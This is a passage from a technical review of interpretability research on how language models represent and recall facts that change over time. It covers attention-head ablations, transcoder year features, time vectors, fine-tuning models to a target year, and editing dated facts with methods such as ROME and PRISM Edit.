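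They subtracted only what each selected head carried from the subject's last token to the final token, leaving the rest of the head's output in place. They did this for all the selected heads at once and counted how often the model's top token changed from the right answer to something else.

Removing this contribution from relation-sensitive heads changed the answer in about 63% of prompts in Llama, 52% in Qwen, 52% in Ministral and 67% in DeepSeek. Removing it from random heads that are in the same layers and normally contribute a similar amount changed the answer in 8 to 12% of prompts. For *time-sensitive* heads, chosen by reversing the score, the range was 2 to 5%.

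The comparison with random heads is a kind of control missing from the work on temporal heads, and the gap is large. But the measure records only that the answer changed, not what replaced it, so a change from Real Madrid to Juventus would count the same as a change to "Portugal". The heads are clearly important for extracting information from the subject's state, but ordinary recall requires that too, so the experiment doesn't show that they help to choose between years.

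### Why time-sensitive heads had so little effect

Park and colleagues found that removing one or two temporal heads made models worse at year-dependent facts. This seems to conflict with the 2 to 5% figure, but the two studies use different definitions of a head that responds to time.

Park and colleagues looked for heads that are important to the answer when the year matters, and the ones they found attend strongly to the year. Niwa and colleagues call a head time-sensitive if its attention *to the subject* changes when the year does. A head that attended to the year's token with equal strength in every prompt would pass on "2010" in one prompt and "2020" in the other. But its attention to the subject might not change at all, in which case it would not count as time-sensitive.

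The studies also differed in what they removed. Park and colleagues disabled the whole head, including any information it carried from the year to the subject or to the final token. Niwa and colleagues removed only the information the head carried from the subject to the final token, so even if they had selected a temporal head, it would still have carried information from the year.

The way the researchers chose the heads may explain why the time-sensitive ones mattered less than random ones. They matched the random heads to the relation-sensitive ones by how much they normally contribute, but they matched the time-sensitive heads only by the number in each layer. Changing the relation usually moves attention more than changing the year does, so the heads that rank highest on the reversed score may be ones that barely read the subject, and removing those should do very little harm.

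So the low figure isn't evidence against temporal heads, but it does suggest that the year's effect on the answer doesn't depend on a special group of heads whose attention to the subject changes with the year.

### From the year to the answer directly

In the direct route, information about the year reaches the final token without passing through the subject. To isolate this route, Niwa and colleagues ran the 2010 and 2020 prompts and recorded what attention carried from the year's token to the final token at every layer. They then ran the 2020 prompt again and added the difference between the two recordings to the attention output at the final token. This *value injection* gives the final token the signal for 2010 while "Ronaldo" keeps its 2020 state.

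The injection was then repeated with every MLP output at the final token held at its value from the ordinary 2020 run. Any recovery that remains can't depend on those MLP layers responding to the injected signal.

With the MLP layers fixed, the recovery was at most 0.01 in any model. Letting them respond added 0.37 to 0.49. So the signal that attention brings from the year is almost useless for choosing a club until the MLP layers at the final token process it.

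We would expect this from the algebra of subjects and years. The state at "2010" contains nothing about Ronaldo, so its signal is the same for every subject, apart from differences in how strongly each head attends to it. The model has to combine that signal with the subject before it can favour the right club, and both are present at the final token by the upper layers.

The researchers also measured how much each MLP layer's output at the final token favours one answer over the other, and compared the 2010 and 2020 prompts. The difference between the prompts was near zero in the lower and middle layers and positive in a band of upper layers. This measurement covers everything that reaches the final token, including information that came through the subject, so it shows where the preference appears but not which route produced it.

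The direct route alone is not enough to determine most answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Real Madrid's margin over Juventus is +4 in the 2010 prompt and −4 in the 2020 prompt. A recovery of 0.37 would move the 2020 margin to about −1, and a recovery of 0.49 would move it to just below zero, so the model would still answer Juventus in both cases.

The direct route restores some support for the time-variable hypothesis, which the offset control had weakened. In part of the computation, the model keeps the year separate from the subject, in nearly the same form for every subject, and combines the two late. But the upper MLP layers might combine them by applying a general rule for using dates, or they might contain a separate response to each familiar combination of player and year.

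### Two routes that add up

The next experiment opened and closed the routes independently. In every layer, the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the year, except the ones they chose. This is stricter than the first knockout test, in which information could have moved between tokens in layers where attention wasn't blocked, a problem Geva and colleagues had pointed out. The four conditions were both routes open, only the subject's tokens attending to the year, only the final token attending to it, and neither route open.

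For each condition they calculated the gain, meaning how much the margin between the right answer and another year's answer improved over the condition with neither route. If the routes work independently, the gains should add:

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} = G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in Llama, Qwen and Ministral, and 7% below it in DeepSeek, the only model in which the difference was significant. The two were also close on individual questions, where the median gap was between 0.00 and −0.02, compared with a median combined gain of between 0.34 and 0.81.

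The two routes together provide 69 to 90% of the gain in the unmodified model. The rest requires other tokens, such as the comma or "played", to read the year as well.

The effects of the two routes can add together even though subject and year have to interact, because the interaction happens within each route. In one it happens at the subject's token, and in the other it happens in the MLP layers at the final token. Each route pushes the model towards the right answer, and the model adds the two contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes something similar for ordinary facts, where several mechanisms, each insufficient by itself, make contributions that add up to the right answer.

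Of the questions that gained from at least one route, 73 to 82% gained from each route separately, counting any gain above zero. With a minimum gain of 0.1 to 0.3, the share falls to between 42 and 66%. In Qwen and DeepSeek, about a quarter of all questions gained nothing from having both routes open. For some of these, the right answer may be the one the model would give without a year.

The direct route contributes about the same amount whether or not the subject's tokens carry information about the year, so it isn't just a backup. The researchers replaced the states of those tokens with states that lacked this information, and measured the direct route again. After they subtracted the effect of the replacement itself, the direct route's contribution had changed by between −0.045 and 0.010, which was indistinguishable from zero in all four models.

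The condition with only the direct route open is the most informative about storage. The subject's tokens couldn't attend to the year, so Ronaldo's state was identical for 2010 and 2020, yet on most questions the year still moved the model towards the right answer. The model must therefore get the information that distinguishes the two years without a year-specific subject state. Either the general state for "Ronaldo" already contains several clubs and some indication of when he played for each, or the upper MLP layers at the final token supply that information once they have both the player and the year.

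The first possibility is the candidate hypothesis. It would resemble what Yan and Jia found for questions with several right answers, where MLP layers promote all the answers before the model narrows them down. The second possibility is compatible with separate entries, provided they sit in the upper layers. The result does rule out that the model uses the year only by retrieving a year-specific entry at the subject's token.

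### Office-holders and footballers

The balance between the routes depends on the kind of fact. Positions held, such as political offices, rely mainly on the subject's state, and membership of a sports team relies more on the direct route. Three measurements agree on this. The ranges are across the four models:

| Measurement | Position held | Member of sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-mediated route's share of the two gains | 64–75% | 20–46% |
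| Effect of patching the subject's state on the target answer's logit, as a share of the normal difference | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Recovery through MLP layers after value injection | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

The pattern continues in two relations with fewer questions. The subject-mediated route's share was about 50% for a person's employer and, in three models, 14 to 34% for a company's owner.

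Individual facts that relied more on the subject-mediated route in one model also tended to do so in the other three, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The balance between routes therefore seems to depend on the facts themselves or on how texts usually mention them, since the models probably learned from much of the same material. Niwa and colleagues do not identify what affects the balance, apart from the relation.

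This makes it less likely that the storage question has a single answer. The model's internal state at a politician's name depends heavily on the year, while the choice between Ronaldo's clubs happens more at the end of the prompt. Ronaldo is therefore a slightly misleading example of the subject-mediated route, which is stronger for prime ministers than for footballers.

### One word order

The subject-mediated route depends on the year coming before the subject, as it does in every prompt. Many ordinary questions put the year last, as in "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", so the model has to combine the name and the year at a later token. If a model answers these questions as well as it answers year-first prompts, it doesn't need the subject-mediated route, and the late combination may be the more general mechanism.

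Niwa and colleagues didn't test this. In English, putting the year after the subject while keeping the answer last either changes the sentence's construction or produces a sentence that is rare in natural text. They could not have separated the effect of word order from the effect of unusual wording. They think the test needs a language in which both orders are natural.

The results also come from a single dataset and one prompt format, and the only time expressions were years from 2010 to 2020. The five examples before each question are dated statements, which may make a model rely on the year more than it otherwise would. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Smaller ones answered too few changing facts correctly to be included, and the interventions took too much compute to run on larger ones. A frontier model is trained on far more dated text and has many more layers in which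 to combine a subject with a year, so it could use the two routes in very different proportions, or use other routes that the experiments didn't test for.

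## Year features inside the MLP layers

Niwa and colleagues traced a direct route in which the signal from the year is almost useless until the MLP layers at the final token process it. This doesn't show what those layers represent, and each one has thousands of neurons. Govindan and colleagues broke the MLP layers of three small models into finer units, called features, and looked for the ones that respond to years. They concentrated on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and repeated the work on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B.

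### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

Neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP layer. It learns to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, but it has many more units and only a few are active at a time, so each one is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it for an input $x$ as

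$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ contains the features' activations. Each feature has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the vector it adds to the output. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises differences from the real layer's output, and the second penalises having many active features. A sparse autoencoder, a more common tool, has the same structure as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input, so it shows what a hidden state contains rather than what the layer does to that state.

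Dunefsky and colleagues also looked at 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features, chosen at random from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### ChronosAlign

The questions come from ChronosAlign, a dataset that Govindan and colleagues built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. It has about 26,000 questions and up to 500,000 question–answer pairs covering 2010 to 2025. Each question has three forms:

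- *Explicit*: In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?
- *Relative*: Who recently won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?
- *Invariant*: Who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?

An invariant question in this sense only leaves out the date. The fact it asks about still changes.

The main experiments covered the years 2020 to 2024. To find the features, the researchers used up to 20 questions per year about sport, politics and culture that the model answered with high confidence. They tested the features on 100 other high-confidence questions.

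### Summing influence over paths

The method for finding which features affect an answer comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and, for a given prompt, freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers. The effect of each feature on later ones is then linear, so a single number can describe each connection. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the resulting graph as a separate error node.

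A feature can affect the output directly or through other features. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strengths of the connections into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, so $A^2$ covers all two-step paths, $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

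Suppose a feature directly supplies 10% of an answer's input and also supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the answer's input. The first feature's influence on the answer is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. A feature's final score is its average influence over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because the connection strengths are absolute values, a feature that suppresses an answer can score as highly as one that promotes it.

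### Sorting features by overlap

Each graph had about 17,000 nodes. Govindan and colleagues kept only the features at the year's tokens and looked for overlap between prompts. If $N_i$ is the set of features in graph $i$, the features common to year $y$ and those common to all years are

$$C_y = \bigcap_{\text{year}(i) = y} N_i, \qquad\qquad C_t = \bigcap_i N_i$$

The researchers describe features in $C_y$ as active only for their year, but the formula includes all of $C_t$, even features that also appear for the years on either side. The size of $C_y$ also depends on the number of prompts, since each added prompt can only remove features.

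This procedure could not have found an entry for a particular subject and year, such as "Ronaldo in 2020", because the explicit questions begin with the year. The hidden state at "2020" doesn't depend on the words that follow, so the same features are active there for every subject, and only their influence on the answer can differ.

Gemma's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits. The years 2020 to 2024 share their first three digits, so the states at those digits are identical too. A feature that responds to "202" would count as common to all five years even if it had nothing to do with time in general.

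### The three classes

| Class | Where in Gemma | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| *Common temporal*: 31 features for all years | Layers 4–7 | "numbers representing years"; "years starting with the number 20" |
| *Common to the year*: about 40 for each year | Layer 4 upwards | Features that respond to 2020 or to 2024 |
| *Chrono-semantic*: the members of the second class that link a period to its content | Layer 4 upwards | The coronavirus pandemic (layer 7); names of politicians and celebrities (layer 4); stock market terms (layer 14) |

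Year-specific features appear in the same early layers as the general ones. Govindan and colleagues conclude that the model computes the two in parallel, rather than first detecting a year and then identifying which one it is.

The researchers expected to find features about events only in higher layers, so the pandemic feature in layer 7 surprised them. To test the chrono-semantic features without relying on the year's digits, they asked Google's Gemini 3 for people, places and events typical of each year from 2015 to 2024, and measured how strongly each feature responded to the resulting texts. In Gemma, most of the features they tested responded most strongly to one or two neighbouring years, and together they covered the decade. The pattern was similar in Qwen and much weaker in Llama.

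These results support a link between years and events, but the charts exaggerate how selective the features are. The researchers rescaled each feature so that its weakest year was 0 and its strongest was 1, which makes a small difference look the same as a large one.

### Suppressing the general features

For both ablation and steering, the researchers changed a feature's activation $n$ to

$$m\,(a + n)$$

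The feature ablation in Gemma used $a = 1$ and $m = -2$, which changed an activation of 10 to −22 and an inactive feature's activation to −2. This reverses a feature rather than removing it. The ablation covered every token except the last two, which belong to "Answer:".

They asked explicit questions and measured the probability of the relative answer (what the model says when asked who won "recently") minus the probability of the explicit answer. A negative number means the model favours the answer for the stated year. For 2020, ablating the 31 general features moved this difference from −0.052 to +0.035, while ablating 31 random features left it at −0.048. (The paper's text gives +0.036 and −0.050.) Ablating the general features changed the sign in all five years, while ablating the random ones changed it in none.

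For 2020, the ablation lowered the probability of both answers, by 0.151 for the explicit answer and 0.064 for the relative one. The preference changed sign because the explicit answer lost more, rather than because the model simply switched to the relative answer. The F1 score for explicit questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.908 to 0.381. This was below the 0.514 the model had scored before the ablation on relative questions, which don't mention the year.

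The preference between the invariant and explicit answers stayed negative in every year, though it rose from −0.241 to −0.089 for 2020. However, the random control results give a starting value of −0.079 for what should be the same unaltered model. From that value, the same change would have ended at about +0.07, and the sign would have changed in the other four years as well. This exception may therefore be an error in the table.

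Other tests in Gemma make the main result more convincing:

- Ablating just the five most important general features brought the preference close to zero in every year and left F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.67.
- The ablation worked about as well when the year came at the end of the question, which closes the subject-mediated route, so these features don't depend on it.
- Scores on a commonsense dataset and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not fall.

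On TAQA, a separate set of dated questions, the ablation shifted the preference by 0.07 to 0.11 for the years 2020 to 2022, but by only 0.05 for 2004 and 0.03 for 2015. Features that represented years in general should have about the same effect for all of these years. The pattern fits the concern about "202", since 2004 and 2015 share only two digits with the years used to find the features.

Ablating chrono-semantic features in layer 12 and above made the model behave more like one that had lost the year and little else. F1 scores were between 0.44 and 0.68, closer to those for relative questions, and both preferences became positive for 2020, 2021 and 2023.

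### The other two models

The random control is convincing only in Gemma. These are averages over the five years, calculated from the published yearly results:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference before | −0.050 | −0.135 | −0.063 |
| After ablating general year features | +0.037 | −0.017 | −0.004 |
| After ablating random features | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.002 |
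| F1, explicit question | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| F1, relative question | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| F1 after ablating general year features | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| F1 after ablating random features | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

In Qwen, random features shifted the preference almost as much as the year features did. The two differed only in the comparison with invariant answers, which became positive with the year features and stayed negative with the random ones. Ablating the year features also lowered Qwen's score from 0.57 to 0.46 on the commonsense dataset and from 0.52 to 0.31 on GSM8K, so it damaged much more than temporal recall.

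In Llama, ablating the random set of features destroyed the model's ability to answer. The preference still ended near zero because both answers had become very improbable. A shift towards zero can therefore mean that the model has stopped working, so the F1 scores are essential for interpreting it. The formula for Llama was $-n$, which does not change inactive features, so the random set must have included active features that the model needs for almost everything.

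A better control would match the random features to the year features by layer and typical activation. With the settings used for Gemma, reversing a strongly active feature is a much larger disturbance than moving an inactive one to −2, so part of the gap in Gemma could come from how active the chosen features were.

### Why amplifying a year worked less well

To steer the model towards a year, the researchers asked a relative question and amplified the features for that year. If this worked perfectly, amplifying the 2021 features would make the model answer "Who recently won...?" the same way as "In 2021, who won...?" In Gemma they used $a = 1$ and $m = 5$.

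Steering raised Gemma's average F1 score from 0.06 to 0.16, or to 0.18 with a slightly different choice of layers. The score was 0.32 when the question stated the year. Qwen's score hardly changed, and Llama's was lower with steering than without it in every year.

Govindan and colleagues say that steering shifted probabilities by only 0.002 to 0.011. The results for Qwen are close to that, but in Gemma the preference moved by about 0.07 on average, not much less than in the ablation. So the year features had an effect in Gemma, though often not enough to produce the right answer. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the steering questions were much harder for the model, as the 0.32 shows.

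Some of the difference was to be expected. An ablation can succeed by breaking any step the model needs to use the year, but steering has to make one particular answer the most likely, which requires that the model has learned that answer.

The researchers suggest three further reasons. They added the year's features at almost every token, which may have made it unclear what the year applied to. The word "recently" was still in the question and worked against the added features. Their method also changed the representation of the year but not how attention heads pass it on.

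A feature's layer may also affect what it does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, including the 2B version. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected patterns in the input and had little effect on the output when amplified, while those in the last third did the opposite. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Many of the year features are in early layers and were chosen by how consistently they appeared, so they may detect a year reliably but have little effect on the model's output.

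A follow-up experiment partly fits this explanation. Govindan and colleagues took the chrono-semantic features from layer 12 upwards and used their average activation for the target year. This gave an average F1 score of 0.185, about the same as the best result with many more features. Subtracting the features of other years as well worked in some tests on French and American presidents, but lowered the score on the wider dataset to 0.12.

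### How separable is time?

The general year features are active for every year, so they can't indicate which year to use. They work more like a marker that a date is present. The model uses them for many different questions, which fits the time-variable hypothesis, but a time variable also needs a part that changes with the year. The year-specific features could provide that part.

These features are also the same for every subject, but the word order guarantees this at the year's tokens, whichever of the three hypotheses is true. Looking for shared year features at the last token of the subject's name would be more informative, although Niwa and colleagues' offset control suggests that much of what matters there is specific to the subject.

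The chrono-semantic features are evidence against a clean split between time and content. When Gemma processes "2020", it seems to retrieve information about the pandemic before it has processed the full question. Geva and colleagues describe models adding information about a subject in a similar way. The model may treat a year partly as a subject with its own attributes. That still wouldn't amount to a separate entry for each subject and year, because an association between 2020 and the pandemic doesn't include where Ronaldo was playing.

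Gemma and Qwen also seem to use these features differently. In Gemma, the most influential ones promote content from the stated year. In Qwen, several have large negative weights and respond most strongly to text with no particular date. Govindan and colleagues suggest that Qwen starts with all periods and suppresses the irrelevant ones, which would resemble selection among stored candidates. The evidence for this is weak because Qwen's transcoders were the worst of the three.

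### Labels and transcoder quality

The first two classes depend on overlap between graphs, so a wrong label would not affect the main ablation results. The chrono-semantic class depends much more on labels, which mostly come from Neuronpedia, an online directory where a language model describes each feature after reading the texts that activate it most. Govindan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and also require the feature's weight to be at least 2.5 standard deviations from the average for that year. But this criterion identifies features with unusual weights, regardless of what the features represent.

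One feature in layer 6 has a label about years and dates, but it also responds to "coronavirus" and "Edo period". *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where Neuronpedia's description of a feature did not match what activated it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features with labels about meaning. These features failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as they did to a rewording in English, and their labels did not indicate this.

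The graphs are also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. It averaged 0.73 for Gemma, 0.60 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't show a year changing where the model attends. Niwa and colleagues found that the year affects attention to the subject less than the relation does, so this omission may matter less here than in other tasks.

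Even a good transcoder may divide a layer in a way that the model doesn't. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. Features with a close match in the other transcoder accounted for only 14 to 30% of all activations, depending on the transcoder's size. Most of the matching features each corresponded to a single neuron of the original model, and such features were rare in early layers, where Gemma 2's general year features are.

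They also found that transcoders readily learn features for common two-word phrases that almost no single neuron represents, but they are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases. The same doubt could apply to a feature for "years starting with the number 20". When Govindan and colleagues traced one basketball question with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, they again found features in the higher layers but few in layers 4 to 7. Retraining Gemma's transcoders from a different starting point and repeating the search would show whether the 31 features reappear.

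## Changing the weights for one year or one fact

To test how a model stores facts, researchers have to change its weights. Some have trained a model further on text or answers from one period, which affects many facts at once, and others have rewritten a single fact. The side effects of these changes matter most, because they show which facts change together.

### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters on text from one year at a time. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data.) They call the resulting change a *time vector*:

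$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the original weights and $\theta_t$ is the weights after training on year $t$. A time vector is a list of numbers, so we can scale it, average it with another time vector, or add it back to the original weights.

The models predicted news text, summarised news articles, and classified political affiliation. Each model did best on its own year and steadily worse on years further away. In the largest T5, performance fell by about 8% per year of distance on political affiliation and 6% on summaries, but only 0.5% on news prediction. Vectors for neighbouring years were also more similar to each other.

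Nylund and colleagues then mixed the vectors for the first and last years of each dataset:

$$\alpha\,\tau_{\text{first}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{last}}$$

They tested the result on the years in between, which neither vector had been trained on. These scores are averages over those years for the largest model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, while higher is better for the other two scores.

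| Weights used | News prediction (perplexity) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Political affiliation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.6886 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.6967 |
| Equal mix of the two | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.7765 |
| The tested year itself | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.8341 |

For political affiliation, the equal mix closed 58% of the gap between the better end year and the tested year. It closed 37% for news prediction and only 8% for summaries.

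This may look like a timeline in the weights only because text changes gradually. News from 2014 shares topics and vocabulary with news from both 2012 and 2016, so a mixture of the two should help with 2014. None of the tasks asked who held an office or where a footballer played.

A second experiment suggests that topics explain at least part of the effect. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned a separate small T5 on each of 58 months. Each model did best on its own month, but it also did slightly better on the same month in other years than on other months. This yearly pattern is more likely to come from topics that recur each year, such as holidays and sports seasons, than from facts such as who holds office.

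Some of the gains may have nothing to do with time. The researchers updated models to later years by adding and subtracting vectors, but just scaling up the original vector also helped on many tasks, although it contained nothing about the later year.

To find which part of the weights matters, they took a small T5 trained on political data from 2015, replaced some of its weights with those of the 2020 model, and tested it on 2020 data. Replacing only the MLP weights raised the F1 score from 0.590 to 0.617, and replacing only the attention weights raised it to 0.610. Replacing everything except the word embeddings (the input vectors for words) raised it to 0.799, almost the same as the full 2020 model. The changes for a year therefore seem to work only in combination, so it is hard to attribute them to a store of facts in the MLP layers.

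### Setting a model to another year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested facts directly. They built TAQA, a dataset of 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They took Wikipedia tables with a date column, had GPT-4 write questions about the other columns, and read the answers from the tables. They checked 200 questions by hand and judged 185 correct. Govindan and colleagues later used TAQA as an extra test.

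The questions don't include a year, so a model can answer for any period. LLaMA 2 70B, whose training data ended in September 2022, scored highest when the researchers marked its answers against those for 2019. They tried to make it answer for a later year by prompting and by fine-tuning. The prompt added a phrase such as "as of year 2022" and five example questions with answers from that year. For fine-tuning, they used 5,000 undated questions with answers for the target year. They chose questions for which the model, when prompted, already gave an answer close to the right one, so that training would teach it as few new facts as possible.

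The first two columns give F1 scores against the answers for 2021 and 2022. The last column gives credit for an answer that was right in any year from 2000 to 2023.

| LLaMA 2 70B | 2021 | 2022 | Any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted to 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompted to 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

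Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the score for that year by 62%, and each fine-tuned model did clearly better on its own target year than on the other year. The method also worked backwards in time, with a model fine-tuned to 2010 scoring up to 2.8 times as high on the 2010 answers as the unchanged model.

The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model had to apply what it learned to other facts. It did not improve most on test questions that resembled the training questions, as would be expected if it were just repeating facts from them. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same kind of question with answers from random years, and on a general question-answering dataset. Neither moved the model to a recent year, so learning the format isn't enough to explain the result.

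The last column of the table is the best clue to what changed. Fine-tuning to 2022 barely changed how often the model gave an answer that was right in some year, but the 2022 score rose from about 31% to about 50% of that rate. Prompting had nearly the same effect without changing any weights. The simplest explanation is that the model had already learned many of the 2022 answers and fine-tuning made it more likely to give them.

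This is evidence that something shared across subjects influences which year's answer the model gives. If facts were stored as separate entries with unrelated codes, training on one table's 2022 answers should have no effect on another table. Separate entries could still fit the result if they all used the same code for 2022 and fine-tuning made that code the default. A career timeline with a movable pointer would also fit, as would a list of candidates with a shared preference for a period.

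This need not conflict with Niwa and colleagues' finding that a shared year offset has little effect at the subject's token. Their offset changed one token's hidden state at one layer, while fine-tuning can change the whole computation, including the direct route to the final token.

TAQA's questions also differ from the Ronaldo example. They average 15.6 different answers each over about 21 years, so many are closer to "Who won this year's award?" than to a question about a player who stays at one club for nine years. A model may well store each year's winner separately and still store footballers' careers more compactly.

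### Outdated bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

A list of bird names contains no information about the telegraph, so the model must have learned about it before this training. As in *Set the Clock*, training on some facts affected answers about others, but here the subjects were unrelated and the training data never gave a target year. The old names seem to have been enough to indicate a period.

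Another explanation is that old bird names appear mostly in old books, and the model may have learned to imitate their authors, including their vocabulary and view of the world. Distinguishing a 19th-century naturalist from a modern writer may not require the same representation as distinguishing Ronaldo's club in 2010 from his club in 2020. Connecting the two would require asking the fine-tuned model about facts that change over time, with the year stated in each question, and checking whether its errors shift towards earlier answers.

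### Overwriting an office-holder

Editing a single fact is a more direct test of separate entries, which predict that changing the current president leaves past presidents intact.

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ATOKE to measure this. It has 8,820 sequences of dated facts from YAGO, a database based largely on Wikipedia. One sequence lists American presidents and their terms, and many others list a player's teams. The researchers found the latest fact in each sequence that GPT-J could recall, then edited the model to hold the next one. They added an invented successor to the end of each sequence so that there was always a next fact.

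ROME, one of the editing methods they tested, treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the layer's input at the last token of the subject, and the value is its output there. ROME changes the weight matrix $W$ so that this key produces a value that favours the new answer:

$$W' = W + u\,w^{\top}$$

For any other key $k$, the edit adds $(w^{\top}k)\,u$ to the output, a multiple of $u$ whose size depends on how strongly $k$ lines up with $w$. If the key for "the United States" is much the same in questions about 2009 and 2017, both questions receive almost the same change. MEMIT spreads similar changes over several layers, and MEND uses a second network to calculate the edit.

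After a single edit, Yin and colleagues asked about the new and previous facts, giving the dates each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. METO, their own addition, edits in the old fact along with the new one and trains the model to predict when each was true.

| Editing method | New fact | Previous fact | New fact, with METO | Previous fact, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
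| MEND | 80.5 | 1.7 | 83.3 | 30.1 |
| ROME | over 99.9 | 2.4 | over 99.9 | 20.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 |

After several edits in a row to the same sequence, accuracy on the earlier facts fell below 0.3%. METO raised it to between 16% and 22% for the three methods. But METO writes the old answer back into the model, so its scores don't show that the original memory survived.

An accuracy of about 2% is weaker evidence against separate entries than it seems, because of how the test was built. In Yin and colleagues' examples, the dates come at the end of the question, as in "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?", so they can't affect the hidden state at "States", where ROME makes its change. The edit therefore affects questions about every period, whether or not the model stores those periods separately somewhere else. The later layers could still use the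 dates to recover the old answer, but ROME's optimization makes the new answer as likely as possible and does nothing to preserve the old one for other periods.

The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the comparison includes no score for the unedited model. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues, unedited GPT-J answered only 7.4% of dated questions about previous facts correctly. Its score on ATOKE before editing was probably higher, since Yin and colleagues chose facts it could recall, but may still have been far below 100%.

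### Can one model hold both answers?

Huang and colleagues argue that this kind of editing faces a geometric limit. For any change $\Delta W$ to the layer, the difference between what it adds for a new date and for an old date satisfies

$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

In Llama 3 8B, the state at the subject token changed little with the date, so the PRISM Edit paper treats the right-hand side as close to zero. Under that approximation, an edit at the subject token couldn't give one answer for 2023 and another for 2025. PRISM Edit instead writes a single vector for both answers.

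They compared it with other methods on TimeConflict, a dataset of 22,708 changes recorded in Wikidata that took effect in 2023 or later, such as Olivia Chow succeeding John Tory as mayor of Toronto. Each method made 1,000 edits to the same model in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of facts for which the model gave both the old and the new answer, each for the correct date.

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | METO | PRISM Edit |
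|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | 1.3 | 27.6 | 95.3 | 28.1 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 19.2 | not reported | 41.2 |

AlphaEdit is a version of this kind of editing designed to leave unchanged the facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues used it to add the old and new answers as two independent edits, and GPT-J then gave both correctly for 95.3% of facts. So the limit can't be as general as they suggest. The inequality only bounds the difference, and a large enough $\Delta W$ can amplify a small difference between keys. Alternatively, the two edits may have blended into one vector from which later layers could extract either answer, as PRISM Edit is designed to do.

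These scores don't measure preservation either, because every method received the old answer as well as the new one. Accuracy on old answers often rose; with AlphaEdit, it went from 15.7% to 49.6% in Llama 3. The experiment measures how easily a model can be made to hold two dated answers, which varies widely with the method and the model. ROME, which inserted single facts almost perfectly in Yin and colleagues' test, scored zero on both old and new answers in Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. That looks like general damage to the model rather than a problem specific to dated facts.

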